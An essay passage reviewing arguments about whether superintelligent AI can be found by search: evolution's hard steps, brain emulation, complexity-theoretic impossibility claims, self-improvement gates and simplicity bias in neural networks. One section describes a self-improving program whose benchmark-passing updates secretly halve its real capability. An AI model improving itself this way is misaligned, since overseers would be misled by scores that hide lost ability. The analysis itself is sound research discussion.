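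Watson accepts part of the criticism but keeps the model. He thinks long waits had to follow some steps, such as the roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing bacteria and an atmosphere with much oxygen in it. If these waits add up to 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, one of which is the appearance of humans. He also suggests testing the model by looking at other planets. If astronomers find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common there, and can rule out sources of the oxygen other than life, the hard-steps model is probably wrong.

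According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", Hanson's model of civilisations that spread through space. The dispute matters less for AI, because programmers don't have to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell. The difficulty that matters for them is getting from a clever animal to a human. Watson counts this as a hard step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a species with technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. That seems to me the best evidence that something difficult lies between a crow's intelligence and a person's.

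Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that evolution faced two especially hard barriers, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. If this is right, AI researchers have an advantage over evolution, because they already have computers that run code and billions of people who use language.

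### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires an estimate of how much computing evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom start with insects because there are so many of them. About 10^19 insects are alive, and if each has about 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10^24 neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes from about one to about 10^10 operations per second, depending on how much detail matters. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation also has to run a billion times faster than evolution did.

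They conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, though the factors they list give about 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so at that rate even 10^31 was a century away.

Running at these speeds for a year would take between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate of about 10^41 operations in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its language model Grok 4. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. Even if training runs used five times as many operations each year, they would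 take about 20 years to reach Cotra's figure.

But evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and from an engineer's point of view most of what it did was wasted. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Animals and their parasites spend countless generations adapting to each other, which does little to make either more intelligent. Intelligence also takes a lot of resources to support, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it has learned anything useful. An engineer could select directly for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests, and could probably judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. The gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's estimate is about 14 orders of magnitude, so the savings could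 close it or leave it hopelessly large.

The computation required could also be higher than these estimates. They cover only brains, and Husfeldt objected that a simulation would need environments as well. More seriously, they assume that simulating evolution on one planet would be enough. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a trillion, engineers should expect to rerun evolution about a trillion times before it produces intelligence, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^53.

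We can build AI without rerunning evolution, which weakens the objection from this gap. Language models trained with a minute fraction of the computing that rerunning evolution would take can already write software and pass university exams, which no animal except humans can do. But they learned to do this from human writing, which took evolution and human culture a very long time to produce.

### Copying a brain

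Engineers might avoid the search by scanning a brain and running the copy as software. This is usually called *whole brain emulation*, and it is one of Bostrom's five paths. Bostrom wrote that once researchers could automatically emulate small pieces of brain tissue, emulating larger brains would be a matter of scaling. Husfeldt answered that he considers scaling the whole problem.

Häggström found this misleading. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, he says that the computation needed to emulate a brain should grow in proportion to the brain's size, or perhaps as a low power of it, but not exponentially. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and a roundworm has 302, so the human brain is about 330 million times as big. If computation is proportional to size, emulating the human brain takes about 330 million times as much. If computation grows with the square of size, the factor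 is about 10^17. If every additional neuron doubled the computation, the factor would have about 30 billion digits.

Husfeldt replied in the comments that he had never claimed exponential growth, and that quadratic growth might be bad enough. He assumed a billion neurons, which is too few for a human brain, and squared that number to get 10^18 operations per simulation step. By his estimate, running 100 steps per second would take 100 billion ordinary computers, and the simulated Einstein might do nothing but drool. He compared this with the "perfectly pleasant way" people already make new brains, much as Bowden had in 1962.

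Another commenter asked why the computation required should grow with the square of the number of neurons, when each neuron has only about 1,000 connections. Husfeldt agreed that there was no particular reason. With 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each and 100 steps per second, the total is 10^16 operations per second, which the fastest supercomputer could do in 2012. A more realistic model of each neuron would raise this to about 10^17, and the most detailed models would raise it to 10^20 or more. I think Häggström won this part of the argument, because emulation would take a lot of computation but far less than exhaustive search.

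It's much less clear that anyone can make the copy. One commenter pointed out that a scan might show that two neurons are connected without showing how strong the connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers would then have to search for the missing values, which could bring back the combinatorial explosion. The commenter expected scanning to improve enough to avoid this.

The roundworm's wiring diagram is some forty years old, but there is still no simulation that does everything the worm does. Progress with larger brains has been faster recently. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a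 map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times that size. As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail, let alone emulated a person.

### Above the human level

A working emulation would only be as intelligent as the person it copied. A commenter on Häggström's post remarked that you can't copy a superintelligence unless you already have one. The rest of the evolutionary argument has the same limit, because evolution on Earth has never produced anything more intelligent than people. The argument therefore needs another premise to reach superintelligence.

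The premise might be that a human-level program can be run faster or copied many times. Husfeldt doubted that this would achieve much. He asked whether an Einstein at ten times the speed would be any better than ten Einsteins, and suggested that Princeton in the 1940s already had roughly ten Einsteins. But a million Einsteins who never slept would achieve much more than ten, if somebody could afford to run them.

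The premise might instead be that better designs lie within reach of ours. Bostrom argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since our ancestors began building one soon after they became able to. If so, it would be odd for improvement to stop at exactly our level. That is a decent reason to expect better designs nearby, but evolution has not yet gone from our design to a better one.

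## Does computational complexity rule out the search?

Even if evolution needed little luck to produce human intelligence, finding a superintelligent program might still be too hard for any method. Computational complexity theory is the study of which problems are that hard. Several authors have used it to argue that nobody will build a superintelligence, or that one couldn't achieve much if somebody did.

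### P, NP and a guest list

Suppose a host is choosing which friends to invite to a party, and the friends have set conditions. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". The host needs a guest list that meets every condition. Computer scientists call this problem *3-SAT*, short for 3-satisfiability, and state it with true-or-false variables instead of friends.

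With *n* friends there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. Three friends give 8 lists, but 100 friends give about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that checks a billion lists per second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. But if somebody hands the host a list, she can quickly check whether it works by going through the conditions one at a time.

*P* is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting names alphabetically is in P. *NP* is the class of problems, such as 3-SAT, for which some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

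A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast way to write guest lists would also give fast ways to solve many problems in scheduling, chip design and code-breaking. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method for 3-SAT exists.

Even then, a method might take only about 2^√*n* steps, which is roughly a thousand for 100 friends. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999, would rule this out. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. The best methods with a proven guarantee take about 1.31ⁿ steps. On the same computer, that would take nine minutes for 100 friends and about five billion billion years for 300.

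All of these definitions concern the worst case. A method that quickly handles almost every guest list but gets stuck on a few contrived ones doesn't count as a polynomial-time method.

### One program or a family of problems

Husfeldt appeals to these conjectures to explain why he expects the search to be hard. His arithmetic rules out only exhaustive search, whereas if P ≠ NP, there are problems that no fast method can solve. But he can't show that finding a superintelligence is one of them, because he can't define the problem.

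Häggström answers that finding a superintelligent program doesn't necessarily require solving NP-hard problems efficiently. Human brains support his point, because people can do physics even though there is no evidence that anybody can solve large, difficult cases of 3-SAT in their head. A program could be much better at physics than people are and still be unable to solve such cases.

NP-hardness also doesn't match the search well, because it is a property of an infinite family of problems, not of any single problem. For one particular party there is always a very fast program, the one with the right guest list already written into it. It is hard to find a single method that works for every party. People who want a superintelligence need to find only one program, so complexity theory doesn't apply until somebody describes their search as one case in a family. The family might be "find a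 short program that passes these tests", for every possible set of tests. Problems like that can be NP-hard, but the sets of tests that make them hard may look nothing like tests of intelligence.

### McDermott's extendible methods

The AI researcher Drew McDermott used P ≠ NP to argue against the intelligence explosion itself in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that an explosion would follow if people built the first human-level AI by an *extendible method*, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the method to get a child twice as clever. McDermott argued that if P ≠ NP, no extendible method exists.

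To get this result, he had to define "extendible" mathematically. His definition requires each round of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable case up to a certain size of some NP-hard problem, and that size must grow each round. A method that did this forever would give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but denied that an explosion requires anything like McDermott's condition. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which doesn't require solving every case of a problem in polynomial time.

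McDermott is right that some abilities would hardly grow. With the 1.31ⁿ method, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 51 more friends in the same time. If intelligence consisted of solving the worst cases of 3-SAT, a self-improving machine would soon gain almost nothing by improving itself. But by that definition people would hardly count as intelligent, because they are terrible at solving such cases.

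### Branwen's reply to the complexity argument

The writer Ramez Naam argued that more intelligent minds are probably disproportionately hard to design. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

The 70 per cent seems to be a slip. If a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, that AI has twice the team's design ability, so in the same time it can build an AI √2 times as intelligent as itself, or about 2.83. The next AIs in the sequence have intelligence 3.36, 3.67, and so on. Naam's conclusion still holds, because the sequence never passes 4.

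In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects that Naam holds the machine's resources fixed. If doubling the computing power doubles the design effort, the ceiling rises from 4 to 8, and a machine that can keep acquiring computers never reaches a ceiling. The square was also only an assumption, so complexity theory doesn't settle whether improvement must stop.

Branwen also reconstructs a broader argument that AI won't change much. In this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. He thinks every step is questionable or false.

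Hardly anybody needs a perfect answer to the worst case. 3-SAT is hard in theory, but programs routinely solve practical satisfiability problems with millions of variables and conditions. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, but researchers have done it for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

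Complexity theory also leaves out how long each step takes. Two agents can face the same exponential growth even if one is a million times faster or has a much better rule of thumb. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that to defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Chess and Go are computationally hard in much the same way, and machines now beat the best human players at both.

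This is a convincing answer to the claim that complexity would keep a superintelligence weak. It is less convincing against Husfeldt, who doubts that anyone will find one. The search is easier because researchers don't need the best possible program, just as a delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route. But people know how to find good routes because they have studied routes for decades, and it doesn't follow that they know how to find good minds.

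### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to formalize the search objection mathematically. They claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as the situations the AI must handle become more complex. Their theorem is about human-level AI, but it is also a concern for anyone who hopes to reach superintelligence by machine learning.

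They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation *s* and something *b* that a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of the string that describes the situation. Behind the examples is a probability distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair turns up. For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The *AI-by-Learning* problem is then:

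Given a size limit *K* and a way of drawing examples from *D*, find a program *A* no longer than *K* such that, with probability at least δ(*n*),

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left-hand side is the chance that the AI does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. So the AI has to beat random behaviour by ε(*n*), and Dr Ingenia has to find such an AI with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) may be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*.

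This requires very little of the AI. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and ε(*n*) is 1/*n*². For situations 1,000 digits long, the AI needs to be right only 50.0001 per cent of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues also give Dr Ingenia error-free data, any learning method that anybody will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

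The proof relies on another problem, called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Somebody can draw examples from a distribution of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is a single digit, and knows that exactly one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program no longer than *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
2. No program that short is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

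With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.5, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by less than one in three billion. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. Trying every short program would settle it, but there are exponentially many of them.

The *Ingenia Theorem* is that AI-by-Learning is intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

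1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human-like behaviour in it, set *K* equal to *k*, and run M on the examples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Since M may fail most of the time, repeat the last two steps many times, though only polynomially many, and keep the program with the best score.
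5. If this program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find something better than chance in one of its runs. If none exists, no short program does noticeably better than chance, so M can't produce one. Either way, the procedure runs in polynomial time and almost always gives the right answer. That would be a fast method for an NP-hard problem, so M can't exist. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast method, even one that uses randomness and occasionally makes mistakes.

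Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems built within the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys" which seem human-like only because people don't test them hard enough. They also deny that engineers could get round the theorem by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because combining the parts efficiently would give an efficient method for the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

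### Guerzhoy's objections

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies what looks like a fatal gap in this argument. He points out that *D* has two meanings in it. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the proof, M has to learn from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which can be almost anything. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on those other distributions. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

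The theorem is about a machine that can learn from any distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn everything. This doesn't imply that no machine can learn human behaviour, just as the NP-hardness of 3-SAT doesn't imply that no host can finish her guest list.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. If the situations are photographs, neighbouring parts of the picture are related, and if the behaviours are chess moves, they mostly follow the rules. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step works as well as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks have been doing so since 2012.

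To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, because nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution described only in words. They would also have to account for the *inductive biases* of learning methods, their built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. For example, one common kind of neural network learns easily from photographs because its biases suit them, although it would fail on arbitrary data. Häggström made much the same point against Dembski. Nobody has proved or disproved that some bias suits human behaviour as a whole.

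A defender of the theorem could point out that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some tasks that can't be learned from examples. For instance, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no machine can predict the result without the key. But other people can't predict it either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for that. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable tasks are interesting in their own right.

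Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in the same journal as the theorem, as *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). In it, he writes that van Rooij and colleagues did prove that, under standard assumptions, systems like today's language models can't learn some functions. He argues that nobody has proved human-level AI intractable, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is achievable.

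Van Rooij and Guest restated their claim in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in 2026, writing that the sun will die out before anybody creates human-level AI through machine learning. They rely on the 2024 proof and don't offer a new one. That proof shows how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, not how many years any particular length would take, so it wouldn't support a comparison with the life of the sun even if it had no gap. Much of the article warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants or as theories of the mind. In Radboud University's publicity for the article, van Rooij says that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". That advice may well be sound even if the theorem is not.

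In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also uses human evolution to argue against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he says, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. But if there are enough planets, the observation selection effect makes such luck less absurd than he suggests. A simpler explanation is that the general problem is intractable but the particular case that evolution solved was tractable.

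### Can a machine recognise an improvement?

A different branch of theory concerns problems that no program can solve in any amount of time, and some of its results apply directly to self-improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automatic check, called a gate, that accepts or rejects each change. They ask whether a gate can be both *sound*, accepting only real improvements, and *complete*, accepting all of them.

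A program's quality score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and must always reach a decision. The first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete.

The proof builds a program that the gate judges wrongly. Let *p* be a program that scores 0. Let *q* be a program that runs the gate on *p* and *q* itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts *q* and 1 if the gate rejects it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement on *p*, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

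The second theorem is that even a machine that doesn't have to judge every proposal can't always find an improvement when there is one, at least if it may never choose a proposal that isn't an improvement. The proof uses a list on which the first proposal scores 1 only if the machine doesn't choose it, and the rest are copies of the current program. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping its code secret makes it harder for anybody to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

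These theorems require a gate that works for every program, including those designed to fool it, and they put no limit on how long a program may run. Moser and colleagues write that the theorems do not imply "that self-improvement cannot occur". Their third theorem shows that a gate can avoid the problem by allowing each program a fixed number of steps and considering a fixed number of proposals. It can then run them all and find an improvement whenever one exists, as measured by the score within the time limit. The trick with *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time.

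The theorems don't rule out finding some improvements by testing. If the current program is known to output 0, a machine can run each proposal for a minute and accept any that outputs 1. Everything it accepts is a real improvement, and it misses only those that take longer than a minute to output 1. Programmers have always worked under the same limits, with no perfect test for whether a change makes a program better, and they have still improved a great many programs.

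Testing has a drawback, which Moser and colleagues illustrate with a series of updates. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and counts only those the program solves within the time limit. At first the program solves all six, but too slowly. Each update makes it fast at one more task and unable to solve another.

| Update | Solved in time (benchmark score) | Solved too slowly | Solved in all (true score) |
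|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update, and the program ends up half as capable as it was. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. This is a real danger for anyone who leaves a machine to improve itself on a benchmark, but it isn't a reason to think that better programs can't be found.

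### Machines that understand their creations

The mathematician Samuel Alexander argues in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) that a machine which fully understands what it builds can only build something less intelligent than itself. He measures intelligence with *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, through ever larger infinities.

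Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, and a program that prints that program stands for 1. A program that runs forever, printing the names of all the whole numbers in turn, stands for ω. In general, if a program prints only names of ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal bigger than all those ordinals. Naming ever larger ordinals takes some ingenuity, because each technique eventually runs out and a new one is needed. He defines a machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal bigger than every ordinal it knows a name for.

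Suppose machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is never wrong. Then A can write a program that prints every name of an ordinal that B knows. Because A knows B is never wrong, it knows that everything on this list is the name of an ordinal. So the new program is also the name of an ordinal, A knows that it is, and this ordinal is bigger than all those on B's list. A's intelligence is therefore higher than B's.

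If designers always know the code and the truthfulness of what they design, each generation is less intelligent than the one before. For readers who reject his measure of intelligence, Alexander also shows that there is no infinite sequence of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because a sequence of ordinals can't go down forever. This limit is weak, since it allows any finite number of generations. For example, a sequence that starts at ω can drop to a trillion and then go down one step at a time.

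The mathematics is sound, but the machines are very unlike real ones. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have unlimited time to think. A machine that thinks a million times faster than another but reaches the same conclusions gets the same score, although speed is much of what people fear about an intelligence explosion. The measure also ignores every ability except naming ordinals, such as playing chess, where a program can beat a programmer who knows every line of its code.

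Even on Alexander's own terms, a designer can get around the argument by knowing less about the machine being designed. Alexander suggests that two machines could each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other, so neither would know the whole code. It would be simpler to give up being certain that the new machine is truthful, as developers of neural networks already have. They can read every number in a network they have trained, but they can't prove that its answers are true, so they test it and use it if it does well enough.

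## Did machine learning find a way that designers had missed?

No theorem so far rules out the search for a superintelligent program, so it makes sense to look at how the search has gone. In his 2015 essay, Husfeldt's example of machine learning was Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He wrote that no existing technique came close to even a fool's intelligence, which was fair at the time. He also thought machine learning was an unlikely route to superintelligence. Almost all progress in AI since then has come from machine learning, so there are now eleven years of evidence on whether he was right.

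### Training is a search

A neural network is a program whose designers choose its structure, mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, but leave the numbers open. These numbers are called *parameters*. Each set of values gives a different program, so choosing a structure picks out one wing of the Library of Turing, and training is a search for a good program in that wing. The wing is very large because the biggest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

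Training begins with random parameters, which usually give a useless program. A *loss function* measures how wrong the program's answers are on a set of examples. The *gradient* shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.

Suppose a program with only two parameters predicts a taxi fare as *a* × distance + *b*. Training starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and the first example is a 2 km trip that cost 9 euros. The program predicts 4 euros, which is 5 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 25. Calculus shows that a small increase in *a* reduces the loss by about 20 times the increase, and a small increase in *b* reduces it by about 10 times the increase. So *a* should go up by twice as much as *b*. Raising *a* to 1.4 and *b* to 2.2 gives a prediction of 5 euros and a loss of 16. Training then repeats this with other trips until the loss stops falling.

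One way to find the gradient is to change each parameter a little and run the network again, but with a billion parameters that would take a billion runs. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the error and calculates the effect of every parameter at once, using only a few times as much computation as a single run. It is like a lock on which every dial shows which way to turn it, so the thief no longer has to listen for clicks one dial at a time.

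The search also needs a way to detect small improvements without already having a superintelligence to compare them with. For language models, ordinary text provides one. Given part of a page, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the actual next word, which is already in the text. If a change in the parameters raises that probability from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, the loss falls slightly, so the search gets useful feedback long before the model can write a sensible sentence.

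### Less insight than Yudkowsky expected

The AI researchers of the 1960s tried to write down the rules of reasoning themselves. Yudkowsky also expected a seed AI to improve itself by understanding its own design. He now accepts that simple designs and more computing power went further than he had expected.

His account fits what happened, though he had not entirely overlooked the possibility. In 2013 he suggested three ways an explosion could start, one of which was that somebody with a lot of money would run existing algorithms on far more computing power than before. Companies did something close to this, using gradient descent, which is decades old, and the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017. They got much more capable systems, but no sudden explosion.

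People kept contributing ideas. *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the general theory of optimization predicts that training should fail. With so many parameters, the search should get stuck in one of exponentially many *local minima*, where the loss is still high but every small change raises it. According to the post, training works because designers deliberately avoid the general case, putting much of their effort into finding structures and starting values that make a network easy to train. These design choices are good examples of Häggström's macro-moves.

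The part that people write can be short. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) mentions an image-recognition network, close to the best of its time, whose design fits into 280 characters of code. The code relies on a large library of existing software, and the network is useless until training sets its parameters. Even with the resources of the known universe, exhaustive search could only cover programs of up to about 58 characters. People found the 280-character program by thinking and experimenting, then used gradient descent to find the long list of parameters, which nobody could have written themselves.

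### Why fitting the examples isn't enough

A program can get every training example right and still do no better than chance on new cases. Suppose somebody wants a rule for whether a mushroom is edible, based on seven yes-or-no questions. There are 2^7 = 128 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible rules. Now suppose an expert supplies the correct label for 64 of the 128 cases. About 2 × 10^19 rules agree with all 64 labels, and they include every possible way of labeling the other 64 cases. A rule picked at random from these will, on average, be right about half of the remaining cases.

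A large neural network can represent nearly all of these rules. Trained networks usually do well on new examples, although statisticians long expected such flexible programs to *overfit*, which means matching the training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) offered an explanation that doesn't involve training. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, filled in its parameters at random up to ten billion times, and recorded which rule each setting produced. Some rules appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all 3 × 10^38 possible rules were equally likely. The formula that fitted their counts implies that the most common rule accounts for about 1 per cent of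 all settings, and that the probabilities of different rules span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common rules were simple. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A rule such as "edible if the answer to the third question is yes" has a short program, but a patternless list of 128 answers has no program much shorter than the list itself. Nobody can calculate this length in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used the list's compressed size instead. Researchers call a network's preference for simple rules its *simplicity bias*.

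### How simplicity bias cancels the numbers

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain why this preference has to be so strong. The number of rules with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. There are about a million rules with complexity 20 and about 10^30 with complexity 100, so a rule drawn at random is almost certain to be complex. In a network with random parameters, the probability of getting any particular rule falls roughly as 2^−*K*. Multiplying the two gives:

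2^*K* rules × 2^−*K* probability for each = about the same total at every level of complexity

The network is therefore about as likely to produce a simple rule as a complex one, even though complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones.

A rule that is wrong about 10 per cent of mushrooms has roughly a 0.9^64 chance, or about 1 in 850, of agreeing with 64 examples. There are few simple rules, so the examples eliminate nearly all the bad ones. But there are so many bad complex rules that vast numbers of them fit the examples by chance. A method that mostly tries simple rules will rarely pick one of these.

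To test the explanation, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias. In one type of network, drawing the starting parameters from a wider range makes complex rules more common. They compared a narrow range with one eight times as wide, and trained both networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes. On the other 64 cases, the network with the weaker bias did much worse whenever the correct rule was fairly simple. Its bias was still strong, with its simplest rules about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but not strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex rules. When the correct rule was very complex, both networks did badly.

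This is stronger evidence than the 2018 counts, because the researchers changed the bias and the results changed with it. They also predicted how complex the trained networks' rules would be, using only random sampling and the chance of fitting the examples, and the predictions matched the main trends. Networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, though those networks were too big to repeat the full calculation on.

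Simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation for modern systems. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks work on new examples at all. They say the progress behind models such as GPT-4 probably also owes a lot to biases that training introduces.

### Networks found by guessing

If simple rules take up so much of the space, it should be possible to find a good network without using gradients. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of doing this. The most extreme, called Guess and Check, set the parameters at random and kept any network that got all the training examples right. The paper reports that, with very few training examples, networks found without gradients did about as well on new data as those trained in the usual way.

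Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a problem with it. They used only 16 images of handwritten digits, all of them a 0 or a 7, and collected 2,000 networks by each method that classified all 16 correctly. They then tested the networks on new images:

| How the parameters were found | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
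| Random guessing | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, with the starting values of the 2023 study | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, with standard starting values | 96.3% |

The starting values in the earlier study were so large that the loss was close to zero as soon as a network got all 16 images right. The gradient then almost disappeared, and training stopped too soon. With better starting values, gradient descent made about a fifth as many mistakes as guessing.

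It is still remarkable that the guessed networks were right 82.8 per cent of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time, because nobody adjusted their parameters and there were only 16 images to go on. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the way the network turns parameters into behaviour. Bad networks that fit the examples exist too, but random sampling is unlikely to find them. When the researchers replaced the usual network with one that had no preference for simple functions, they couldn't reproduce the result.

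The advantage of gradient descent over guessing seems to depend on the network. Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider helped gradient descent but did little for guessing, while adding layers made both worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model that theorists often study, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) says that researchers have confirmed the similarity between guessed and trained networks only on small versions of the handwritten-digit data, so it may not hold for a large language model.

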